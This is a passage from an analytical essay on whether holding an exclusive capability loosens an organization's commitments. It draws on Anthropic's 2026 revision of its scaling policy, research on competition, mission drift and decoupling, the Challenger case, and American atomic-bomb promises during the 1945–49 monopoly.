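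There is some evidence that one company's commitments can lead others to strengthen theirs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in September 2023. Anthropic did not have the strongest model at the time, which supports the point that a company in second place can have this influence. Governments were also asking AI companies for such policies that autumn, so Anthropic's example was probably not the only cause. A company's example can also weaken others' commitments, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own.

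The race to the top depends on competition, because good practices help an organization recruit people only while those people have comparable places to work. An organization with an exclusive capability might attract them regardless of its practices, because nobody else has the technology. Amodei's argument therefore applies better to a leader with close rivals than to one that nobody can match.

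Amodei's proposals help test whether rivalry really is the obstacle. A company that finds its promises too hard to keep because of rivals should want laws that bind those rivals too. Williams and Freund made this point in early 2026 and thought Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own reasoning implied. By November, Amodei was calling for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the pace of development. This is what we would expect if the view were right, but rules that slow everyone also help preserve the current ranking, so a leader could want them for selfish reasons.

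In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever other companies did. He left limits on the rate of progress, which would demand more of the company, to coordination with governments and rival companies.

### Experiments on competition

If rivalry weakens promises, competition should make people behave worse in controlled experiments. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Competition and moral behavior*. They invited research teams to design online experiments, received 95 designs and randomly selected 50, of which 45 went ahead. They then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to these experiments, each of which compared people who competed with people who did not.

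The designs differed greatly. In one, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for pay, and competitors could earn a bonus by reporting a higher score than a stranger did. In another, competitors tried to win £10 in a tedious task with on-screen sliders, and the researchers then measured how much of a separate 50 pence they gave to charity.

On average, competition worsened behaviour by about 0.085 standard deviations, less than half of what psychologists usually call a small effect. A randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor roughly 52 times in 100. The results varied widely between designs. Eight gave some evidence of harm and two gave some evidence of improvement. The half of the designs that other teams had rated best showed no clear effect.

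Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in harm between the 26 designs where bad behaviour helped a person to win and the other 19. One would expect more harm in the first group, but they had limited statistical power to detect a difference.

In an article republished by Medical Xpress (2023), researchers from the project reported that people who lost a number-guessing game became 0.34 standard deviations more dishonest afterwards, while the winners did not change. They suggested that falling behind, rather than competition itself, may cause the dishonesty. The finding was exploratory, and nobody had yet replicated it. If it holds, a lead may prevent promises from weakening without strengthening them. However, the winners' game was over, whereas a leading company still has to worry about losing its lead.

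Results varied widely across 45 reasonable designs, which is a reason not to trust any single design, including the Swiss ones. The laboratory evidence against power may therefore be no stronger than the evidence against rivalry, even though the Swiss experiments found a much larger effect. The online participants also competed with strangers for small sums. A company that could lose its business might react much more strongly, or its board and lawyers might hold it back.

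### Admitting to a lead

An organization that promises to be careful once it is securely ahead only has to keep that promise when it accepts that it is. It has good reasons to doubt it. A rival may be hiding its best model, a foreign government may be funding a secret project, or the lead may have disappeared since last month. These fears can be sincere and still last as long as the lead does, in which case the organization never exercises the restraint it promised.

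In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April 2026, Mowshowitz worried that rivals' behaviour would become an almost universal excuse for going ahead, however great the risk. He thought at the time that Anthropic was arguably in the lead. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever made a long and costly pause. Anthropic announced its pause in general releases eight months later, and it is too early to know whether the pause will be long or costly.

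A company can reduce this problem by defining a lead before it has one. Anthropic did so in February, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept the clause and added that the company might also pause in other circumstances. With a written definition, outsiders can at least ask whether the company meets it. They can also notice if its executives tell investors that it is far ahead but tell regulators that rivals are close.

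The definition helps less if it is hard to meet or easy to change. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's threshold for a "highly capable" model as a very high bar, and the company revised that threshold in April and again in July. The promise also requires clear evidence of a lead, so it does not apply if there is serious doubt about one. A stricter clause would require the company to act as the leader unless it could show that a rival was close.

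Outside evaluators could help to settle the question, but evaluators with access to only one company cannot see another company's secret models. To measure a lead, they would need access to several companies and permission to compare what they found. The holder's rivals would have to cooperate, and they may not want to reveal how far behind they are.

### Predictions

If a lead protects commitments, we would expect an organization to keep or tighten them while no rival can match it, and to loosen them when a rival closes in or its leaders start to expect one. The timing of the loosening should therefore follow the rival's progress more closely than the organization's own. Commitments that slow the organization down, such as promises to pause, should weaken, while those that barely affect its speed, such as promises to publish a report or appoint a safety officer, should survive.

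If this view is right, the holder should also loosen its commitments less than the organizations chasing it. Close followers should loosen theirs most, because saving a little time could put them in front. Organizations far behind are harder to predict, since they may have little hope of winning and so little to gain from cutting corners.

This view conflicts most sharply with the view that advantage corrupts over what happens when a rival catches up. The rival's arrival should weaken an organization's promises if the lead was protecting them, but help restore them if they had slipped because outsiders lost leverage over the organization. An organization that loosened burdensome promises while its leaders privately believed their lead was secure would be strong evidence against the protective view. Showing this requires a record from the time of how close the leaders thought their rivals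 were, because an organization can always name a rival afterwards.

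## The views that revised wording reflects learning, or never bound anyone

Defenders of an organization that loosens a promise may argue that the promise was a bad one, and that the organization learned this by trying to keep it. Cynics may argue that nobody ever meant it. On either view, exclusive access to a powerful capability did not change what the organization values. A company that rewrites its policy after building an unrivalled model may have learned something from building it, or may only have changed what it shows outsiders. People who blame the change on power or rivalry assume instead that the organization meant the promise and had good reason to keep it.

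### When drift helps

Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019) argued in *Anchors Aweigh* that mission drift, which most people who write about it treat as a failure, can also be a sensible response to a changing world. They define drift as outsiders' perception that an organization's conduct no longer fits what they took the organization to be.

Grimes and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that an organization answers to people whose values differ and change over time. Some American liberal arts colleges, for example, adopted new techniques for managing enrolment and found that these brought in market values that clashed with older ones about teaching. Under such pressure, an organization begins to act out of character. Outsiders then ask whether it is still true to itself (authenticity) and whether it is keeping up with its surroundings (responsiveness). An organization can do well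 on one and badly on the other.

Grimes and colleagues expect outsiders to forgive a change more readily if leaders clearly planned it, and to see it as more responsive if it affects the core of the business. Drift should therefore help most when leaders deliberately change something central because the world has changed. Google set out to organize the world's information and later moved into robotics and health. Observers mostly saw these moves as a planned extension. The video rental chain Blockbuster stayed closer to its original business and began renting DVDs online only in 2004, seven years after Netflix was founded.

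"Help" here means helping an organization's reputation and survival. Grimes and colleagues concede that drift that benefits an organization may not benefit society, and for promises about dangerous technology, the effect on society matters more.

They also describe how organizations respond when outsiders object to a change in conduct. Leaders may play the change down, justify it as part of the original mission, or restate the mission broadly enough to cover both the old and new conduct, as when Apple Computer became Apple. If none of this works, they may change how they run the organization. A revised mission statement that announces a new direction may therefore describe a change that has already happened.

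The theory from Grimes and colleagues also suggests that spare money does not always help an organization keep its promises. They expect organizations to change their core business most when leaders have very little freedom over money or a great deal of it. Poor organizations follow whoever pays them, much as the TVA in Selznick's account accommodated its supporters. Rich ones can afford undisciplined experiments, such as America Online's $165 billion purchase of Time Warner when its share price was at a record high. Organizations with just enough money should change least. Grimes and colleagues illustrated these propositions with examples but did not test them.

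Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, replied that nobody can say what counts as drift without first saying what a mission is. Grimes and colleagues had treated a mission as a single purpose that everyone understands, but many organizations have several purposes. Some give each purpose its own department, so one audience thinks the organization is keeping to its mission while another thinks it has betrayed it. Others try to combine their purposes, which makes it unclear what to measure drift against. For example, a nanotechnology start-up that does more basic research may be neglecting its products or investing in better ones.

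The reply matters for AI companies that say they must build advanced models to make them safe. Someone who accepts that claim may think that continuing to build after a worrying test serves the mission, while someone who thinks safety comes first would say it abandons the mission. They may disagree about whether the company has drifted even if they agree on all the facts.

Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also objected that Grimes and colleagues had blurred the distinction between drift and strategic change. Earlier researchers had mostly used "drift" for a slow, unintended process that people recognize only afterwards. They also expected outsiders to punish a deliberate departure from the mission more harshly than an accidental one, at least in organizations with a single mission. If so, leaders who have honestly changed their minds have a reason to keep quiet about the change.

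### Measured drift in microfinance and hospitals

Researchers have measured drift most thoroughly in microfinance, which provides small loans to people banks don't serve. Many lenders began as charities and later became companies with shareholders. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in the field, accused some of them of abandoning the poor.

D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2016), in *From NGOs to banks*, studied 66 lenders that made this change, using data from 1993 to 2011. The average loan was $566 before the change and $1,368 after it. The increase remained when the researchers scaled loans by national income per person, so rising incomes do not explain it. Larger loans often go to better-off customers, so the researchers could not rule out mission drift.

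For costs and interest rates they went further than a simple comparison. They used each lender's record as a charity, along with its size, its age and wider economic trends, to predict what would have happened without the change:

effect of the change = actual value − predicted value

Interest income as a share of lending fell from 39.5 to 33.6 percent on average, and an estimated 3.9 percentage points of that fall came from the change itself. Borrowers apparently paid less, so it is hard to call the change a betrayal. The lenders also accepted savings deposits from many more people, a service most countries do not let charities offer.

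In 2008 Women's World Banking, a nonprofit, compared lenders that had become regulated institutions with similar lenders that had not. According to MicroCapital's summary of results for 27 converted lenders and 25 others, the share of borrowers who were women fell from 88 to 60 percent at the converted lenders, and these lenders' loans were two to three times as large as those of the comparison group. But *Microfinance mission drift*, an analysis of 379 lenders in 74 countries between 2001 and 2008, found no evidence of drift in the industry as a whole. The findings are compatible because only a small minority of lenders had changed their legal form.

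Average loan size is also an unreliable measure of whom a lender serves. Suppose a charity lends $200 each to 1,000 poor people, becomes a company, and adds 500 shopkeepers who borrow $1,000 each. Its average loan rises from $200 to $467 even though it still serves all its poor clients. The share of borrowers who are women can fall in the same way while their number grows.

A change of ownership does not always have the effects people fear. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that converted to for-profit status with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins improved by 1.8 percentage points more at the converted hospitals. The researchers found no change, relative to the comparison group, in death rates among older patients on public insurance or in the share of patients who were poor.

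None of these organizations held an exclusive capability. D'Espallier and colleagues describe the change at the microfinance lenders partly as a response to fierce competition. The studies do show that new owners and new money can change whom an organization serves, even without an exclusive capability. But they measured clients, prices and results rather than stated values, so they can't show how such an advantage affects an organization's promises.

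### Karnofsky's case for dropping fixed commitments

Anthropic gave rivalry as one reason for rewriting its safety framework in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change, put more weight on learning. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He wrote that the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws, and that neither new alarm about current models nor a recent loss of hope in regulation had prompted it.

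Karnofsky thinks fixed commitments worked when the goal was difficult but achievable. Anthropic had promised to make it hard to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. To keep it, staff had to build filters into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and coordinate with other companies that sell access to the models. Karnofsky doubts so many departments would have cooperated without the policy.

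Other goals were out of reach. People at Anthropic generally took the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once the company's models crossed certain thresholds, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without a pause, possibly of several years, or restrictions that would slow the company about as much. He thought this distorted the staff's judgement, because people assessing a model have a strong reason not to find it dangerous if doing so would trigger a requirement that nobody can meet.

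He also doubted that there was a clear danger threshold, because Anthropic had trouble telling whether a model had crossed it. The company had adopted its stricter weapons safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic no longer commits to the most demanding safeguards and only recommends them to the industry. In their place, it introduced regular reports on the risk from its own models and a public "roadmap" of goals that it considered ambitious but achievable. Missing one of these goals would embarrass the company but would not require it to stop development.

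Karnofsky makes a good case that impossible requirements encourage people to reach convenient conclusions. But under his remedy, Anthropic now bases many of its goals on what it can manage, rather than on what would make its models safe, as it originally did. If the achievable measures are not enough, staff can report this honestly and the company can still carry on. Karnofsky replies that he never expected a company to make a long pause because of such a policy, and that a promise nobody will keep does little good. Critics pointed out that he has a financial stake in Anthropic. His account of the old policy's flaws may still be right, but it needs support from people who have no such stake.

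### "Binding to the mast"

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to what Anthropic's staff had told them about the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reported that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy "binds them to a mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some employees had told Habryka that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

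Mowshowitz collected the competing accounts. In an earlier online exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, answered that the conditions were very clear and quoted the company's commitment to pause whenever its models outpaced its safety procedures. Hubinger now maintains that he was explaining what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks critics took that exchange out of context. He prefers the new policy but concedes that he and many colleagues presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this reflected "pretty poor judgement".

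The written record gives some support to both sides. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and the second version had an escape clause that allowed it to lower its safeguards if another leading developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. A careful reader could have seen that the promise depended on what rivals did. But the old clause applied only if a rival was at the threshold or close to it, and Mowshowitz reads the new policy as allowing Anthropic to reach it first.

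Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he objects that people took jobs at the company, or stopped criticizing it, because they believed the promise. Even if Anthropic stopped keeping its promise because it learned that making it was a mistake, the company still owes something to the people who relied on that promise.

People at Anthropic also disagreed about the lesson. Karnofsky stressed design flaws. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, doubted that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Sam Bowman, a researcher, thought the company had misjudged how willing governments would be to act. All three can be right, and learning and rivalry are not always separate explanations, because a company can learn that its rivals are reckless.

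### Promises as display

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's policy. He said that every time an AI company had promised to do something safe and expensive later, it had backed out "as soon as the bill comes due". On this view, the February revision changed the company's stated values but not its actual ones.

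In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered a general theory of why organizations write promises they do not follow. They argued that organizations adopt many policies and departments because respectable organizations are supposed to have them, and that an organization without them loses support even if it does its work well. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, so an organization that enforced all of them would work worse. Organizations can solve this problem by decoupling, which means keeping the rules officially in place while letting staff work without strictly following them.

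Meyer and Rowan described how this works in practice. Managers set goals too vague to fail ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), avoid collecting figures on results, and leave the work to professionals they trust. Inspection becomes ceremonial, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate because they often find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to look closely.

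Meyer and Rowan expected the widest gaps where results are hard to judge, as in schools and research units. AI companies are a similar case, since nobody has a reliable measure of how safe a new model is. Meyer and Rowan also noted that an organization can promise to reform, but that doing so means admitting its present arrangements are inadequate. AI companies can partly avoid that admission, because many of their promises concern models that do not exist yet.

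Meyer and Rowan did not think of this as fraud. People who believe in the display often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and they thought the display might even be the best way to get good work out of people. Karnofsky's account of the weapons filters is some evidence that safety policies can have this effect, and it also counts against the harsher view that the promises never influenced anyone.

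Nils Brunsson went further in treating inconsistency as useful. *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986) argued that organizations face incompatible demands and satisfy them separately through what they say, what they decide and what they produce. An AI company might offer its critics a strict policy, its staff a well-funded safety team, and its customers a new model every two months. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), Brunsson drew on ten years of studies and interviews with managers to show how a conflict between ideology and action can help an organization survive. Strong language would then not be evidence of careful conduct, and an organization might need it most when its conduct is hardest to defend.

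Such a gap can arise without anyone planning it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) conducted 169 interviews with company executives and 190 with outside stakeholders. They found that decoupling can result when managers sincerely try to learn what is expected of them while the demands conflict and keep changing. Brandtner, in *Decoupling Under Scrutiny*, compared American nonprofits' survey answers about their management with what they wrote on their websites, and found that professionalism and evaluation helped to prevent inconsistencies.

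### How deviations become normal

Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger describes people who acted carefully and in good faith. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The design allowed for no erosion. The engineers studied the damage, calculated that a ring could survive more of it, noted a second ring behind the first, and accepted the risk. When they found damage after later flights, they reasoned similarly, and each safe landing seemed to confirm their reasoning. In January 1986, engineers at the booster manufacturer objected to a launch in unusually cold weather. Managers overruled them, a joint failed, and all seven astronauts died.

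Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. In her account, nobody decided to lower the standard. The engineers and managers followed their procedures, and they based each new judgement on the last one they had accepted instead of on the original design.

The NASA case is a problem for the view that revisions reflect learning, because the engineers did learn from real data but drew the wrong lesson. An organization can therefore be sincere about why it changed a rule and still be wrong to change it. Chris Painter of METR had a similar worry about Anthropic's revision. He said that without fixed thresholds there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

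Vaughan's work also suggests comparing each version of a policy with the first version as well as the previous one, because several small changes can each look reasonable but together remove most of a promise.

### Telling learning from excuse

An organization might say "Experience has shown that this rule does not work" because it has learned something or because it wants to be rid of the rule. Its conduct before and after the revision gives some indication of which.

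An organization's claim to have learned is more believable when it said in advance what would change its mind. The imaginary company that promised to pause after a failed test might have added that it would drop any test that raised false alarms on models known to be harmless. If it later dropped such a test, it would be keeping its word. Anthropic partly meets this standard. It had said in an escape clause that reckless rivals might lead it to lower its safeguards, but it had not named unachievable goals as a reason, and it replaced the policy instead of invoking the clause. Karnofsky began arguing for the change a year before it took effect, so his reasons were not a last-minute excuse for a particular release.

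New evidence should also tighten some promises. Rules written in ignorance will be too strict in some places and too lax in others, so an organization whose revisions all loosen its rules has probably been looking for reasons to loosen them. Unannounced changes also weaken the claim that an organization has learned something, because people who have learned something usually have no reason to hide it. Anthropic tightened its reporting duties in February, and its risk reports must now cover models it uses only internally. But reporting is far less burdensome than pausing, and the promises that are hardest to keep are a better test of whether new evidence tightens rules as well as loosening them.

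A revision that costs an organization money is the hardest sign of learning to fake, since few organizations would invent a reason to lose money. When Anthropic tightened its safeguards in 2025 on uncertain evidence, it took on extra work and annoyed some customers. The 2026 revision lost it some trust but let it avoid a possible pause of years. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting the change before it had to break the old promise. Even so, the largest lesson Anthropic says it learned was also the most convenient, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether it would have accepted an equally inconvenient one.

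These signs are only probabilistic. A rule may really be unworkable, and the discovery may really save money.

### Predictions

| Test | If organizations revise because they learn | If the words were display |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Revisions follow new evidence, such as a test result or an accident | Revisions follow outside attention, such as a scandal or a new law |
| Direction | Some promises loosen and others tighten | The wording moves towards whatever the audience wants, and practice hardly changes |
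| Comparison with organizations that lack the capability | Those with the same evidence make the same changes | Those with the same audience use similar words, whatever they do in practice |
| Reversal when the advantage ends | The old wording stays gone unless new evidence supports it | The old wording returns only if the audience asks for it |

The learning view is hard to test by the timing of a revision, because people often get the evidence by building the new capability. The holder may also know things that nobody else can know yet, in which case it would revise its promises alone, just as it would if the advantage had corrupted it. The two explanations should be easier to tell apart once rivals catch up, because rivals with similar evidence should reach similar conclusions and make similar changes. If several of them build equally powerful models and find the stricter promise workable,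 the holder's claim to have learned otherwise looks weak. Records showing that leaders chose the new wording first and collected the reasons afterwards would weaken the claim even more.

The display view, that stated values never bound anyone, has the opposite difficulty, because almost any wording is compatible with it. It is a claim about how organizations act, so the best evidence against it would be an organization that kept a promise against its own interests when no outsider could have discovered a breach.

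## American promises on the atomic bomb before, during and after the monopoly

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American atomic monopoly from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. American leaders made promises about the bomb before, during and after this period.

Over this period, the United States promised to share the work with Britain and to put atomic energy under international control.

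### Sharing with Britain

Britain started the first concerted bomb programme but could not spare the resources in wartime, so its scientists joined the American project as junior partners. Roosevelt and Churchill set the terms at Quebec in August 1943. In Atomic Archive's text of the *Quebec Agreement*, they promised never to use the bomb against each other and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent".

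The two governments were more careful about information. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department's atomic energy adviser, Arneson, quotes the clauses. Scientists working on the same problem would exchange everything, but the governments would share information about the design and operation of large plants only where this helped to finish the wartime project sooner. Churchill also let the president decide what Britain would get from any commercial use after the war.

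A year later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a broader promise. "Full collaboration" on military and commercial uses should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". When Roosevelt died in April 1945, his officials had no authenticated copy of this note. Churchill had a photograph of it flown out to them, and the text survives with his covering letter in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. According to the Department of Energy, the new president, Harry Truman, had not known the note existed.

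The United States kept the consent clause during the war. In July 1945, shortly before the first test, British representatives formally agreed to the bomb's use against Japan. The United States stopped sharing information with Britain soon after Japan surrendered. The new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, later complained that American officials had told the British to expect nothing more until the governments made new arrangements.

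The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, went to Washington in November 1945 for talks on atomic energy. Shortly before he arrived, Truman told reporters he did not believe that Roosevelt and Churchill had reached a secret agreement at Quebec about peacetime atomic energy, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. They had reached one, in the Quebec agreement's clause about commercial use. On 16 November Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy".

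By April 1946 Attlee and Truman disagreed about what those words meant. Attlee thought they meant at least a full exchange of information and a fair division of uranium. Truman thought they covered only basic science. He printed his reply to Attlee in his memoirs (*Control of Atomic Weapons*). In it, he wrote that nobody had told him the memorandum would oblige the United States to help Britain build an atomic plant, and that he would not have signed it if they had.

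Truman may have been reinterpreting the promise, or he may always have understood it that way. The evidence from before the quarrel points both ways. On the day of the signing, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, and Sir John Anderson, Attlee's adviser, drafted terms for a formal agreement that provided for full cooperation in basic research but left plants to later arrangements, to be made if both sides found them advantageous. This supports Truman's reading. American officials then drafted an agreement providing for full and effective exchange of the information each country needed for its own programme, which supports Attlee's. Arneson records that American doubts became acute when Britain announced plans for large reactors to make plutonium, because the Americans worried about helping to build such plants in a country so exposed to attack. Truman's narrower reading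 therefore had some basis, but the Americans insisted on it only when the broader one would have meant helping Britain build those plants.

Canada, the only other signatory, avoided giving an opinion. Attlee urged King to take a strong line, but King's embassy replied that Canada had always given the United States full information about its own work. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946) described this reply as a way of escaping the question.

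The Americans also had a legal objection. Members of the United Nations must register new international agreements, and publishing an atomic pact with Britain might have upset the talks on international control. The British proposed recording the new terms in the minutes of the joint committee that oversaw the partnership. The Americans replied that they would still have to report the terms because they changed the basis of cooperation. Less than two years later, when the Americans wanted British uranium, they recorded a new arrangement in the same committee's minutes and kept it secret.

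### The McMahon Act and the uranium bargain

Congress then made most sharing illegal, with no exception for Britain. Senator Brien McMahon's bill moved the bomb project from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The bill at first offered some international exchange of scientific information, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. By the time Truman signed it in August 1946, it allowed the death penalty for passing on "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information. Industrial exchanges had to wait until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, according to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for Congress.

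Congress had not known about the wartime agreements. According to British accounts, McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if he had seen the Quebec Agreement. Opinion also hardened when news broke during the debate that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Much of the breach may therefore have come from ignorance and alarm, rather than from the United States deciding that it could do as it liked.

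This excuse is stronger for Congress than for the president. Truman's officials knew about the agreements but did not tell Congress during the debate. Truman had also refused Attlee's request more than three months before the Act passed, so the law confirmed a decision he had already made. He wrote that he could see any bill would "seriously hamper" cooperation with the British, but he still signed the Act.

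In June 1947 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador of a feeling in London that Washington had not kept to the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. The ambassador replied that the law bound the American government, according to his report, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (Douglas, 1947).

The consent clause ended in January 1948, in the middle of the monopoly. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper had learned of it and pressed hard for its removal. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that in 1947 they discussed the clause with officials in connection with Marshall Plan aid, which Britain badly needed.

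The administration also wanted uranium. Under an interim deal, the United States and Britain split new ore equally, so ore piled up in Britain while American bomb plants ran short. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told a congressional committee that the British had about 3,200 tons and came to the negotiations with instructions not to give up any of it. He said they eventually conceded two years of the Belgian Congo's entire production and most of their idle stock.

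The new arrangement, called a *modus vivendi*, replaced the Quebec Agreement. It let the two sides exchange information in areas that both approved and American law permitted, on terms that Lovett described as "heavily loaded in our favor". He was also pleased to have eliminated the "embarrassing political provisions", including the consent requirement.

This was an open renegotiation between governments, and Britain agreed to it. But Britain was much the weaker party, and the Americans were removing a restraint on the use of a weapon that only they had. Their advantage was limited because they still needed ore from other countries, and without that need Britain might have got nothing.

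### The offer of international control

On international control, the United States' stated values became more generous after it acquired the bomb. In their 1944 note, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the project so that the bomb could be put under international control. Truman made such control a public aim only after the bombs had been dropped.

In a speech on 27 October 1945, Truman called possession of the bomb a "sacred trust". According to Wu, his policy rested partly on the principle that no nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons for long. But holding the bomb in trust did not require him to share it, and earlier that month he had told reporters that other countries would have to work out how to make bombs themselves. Truman, Attlee and King then offered to share basic science with all nations, while withholding industrial knowledge until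 there were safeguards against its use in weapons.

Henry Stimson had urged Truman, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, to approach the Soviet Union without first demanding changes in its political system. Truman also faced political pressure in the other direction. In December Senator Vandenberg went to the White House to protest against plans to proceed by stages. Time's *International Safety in a Package* reported that he left with Truman's promise to release no atomic secrets until a full security system was working.

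That same month, American and British officials privately reaffirmed a policy of seeking "exclusive control" of uranium deposits wherever they were, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. The secretary of war saw no alternative until there was a wider agreement. Gordin puts the two countries' share of the world's known uranium at 97 percent. A government can sincerely seek an agreement while preparing for it to fail, but the United States was secretly working to extend an advantage it was publicly offering to give up.

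The fullest version of the offer came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson, advised by a board under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The board's leading scientist was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The board doubted that inspectors could ever be enough, because the early steps in making reactor fuel and bomb material are the same. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the system collapsed. Nations could still do research and generate power, using fuel that the board wrongly thought it could make unusable in weapons.

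Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch did not want to just deliver somebody else's report, and the plan he presented in June differed from that report in several ways.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | None specified | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack |
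| Security Council veto | No change proposed | No veto over punishment |
| Early steps | Gradual sharing of knowledge, beginning with raw materials | A survey of uranium resources, including the Soviet Union's |
| American bombs | Production continues until the authority exists, and bomb designs come last | Production stops and the bombs go only once controls and punishments are in force |
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns them | Private companies may run them under licence or inspection |

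Historians disagree about how much Baruch changed the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats enforcement as his only major change. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think he made the whole plan more hawkish. They describe the uranium survey as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn where Soviet uranium was and then withdraw, having given up little. Baruch's refusal to surrender the bombs early was less of a departure, since the Acheson-Lilienthal report had also left their surrender until late in the process.

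Abolishing the veto would have gained the United States very little. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that if the agreement broke down, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, with or without a vote. But the Soviet Union expected to lose most votes, so it was almost certain to refuse. The promise was loosened because the general commitment to accept international control stayed the same while the conditions for carrying it out became harder to meet.

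The talks would probably have failed anyway. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and discuss enforcement afterwards. In private, a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted freedom to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Soviet scientists, helped by spies, were already working on a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail, and that by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

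Baruch's harder terms may have reflected what American officials learned between February and June 1946, when a Soviet spy ring was exposed in Canada and the Soviets missed a deadline for leaving Iran. But the monopoly had also made the bomb harder to give up. The United States had discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946, and Wu writes that it tried to use the bomb as a substitute for troops. Giving up the bomb would then have been a much greater sacrifice than it had been the previous autumn.

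Oppenheimer thought Soviet obstruction was only part of the explanation. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), he accused American politicians of calling for openness while guarding their own secrets.

### Restraint during the monopoly

Even so, the United States did not use its monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, the only country likely to end that monopoly. Some prominent people called for starting or threatening a preventive war, but Truman never adopted the idea, and so kept the most important part of his "sacred trust".

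In the early years Truman may have had little choice but to refrain from attacking the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe put the American stockpile at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, whose army could have advanced into Western Europe in response. By 1949 there were more than 100, which makes weakness a somewhat less convincing explanation for why he still did not attack.

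Civilian control of the weapons is better evidence, because officials felt its drawbacks at the time. The McMahon Act gave custody of the bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission. In July 1948, with Soviet forces blockading Berlin, the secretary of defense asked Truman to transfer them to the armed services, which would have to use them at short notice if war came. Truman refused, even though the crisis was serious and the military reason for relaxing the rule was plausible.

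### After the Soviet test

The Soviet test surprised nearly everyone in Washington. The international talks, already deadlocked, ended in November 1949. Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers opposed building the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered work on it in January 1950. In 1951, during the Korean War, he transferred a small number of complete atomic bombs to the air force, and over the rest of the decade the military took custody of most of the arsenal. The United States thus kept its bombs in civilian custody throughout its monopoly and handed most of them to the military only after it had a rival. Rivalry was one reason for the change. Another was that later weapons came with their nuclear material sealed inside, which made separate civilian storage impractical.

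The government continued to reject preventive war. In 1950 its main strategy review, NSC 68, advised against it. The review also advised against promising never to use atomic weapons first.

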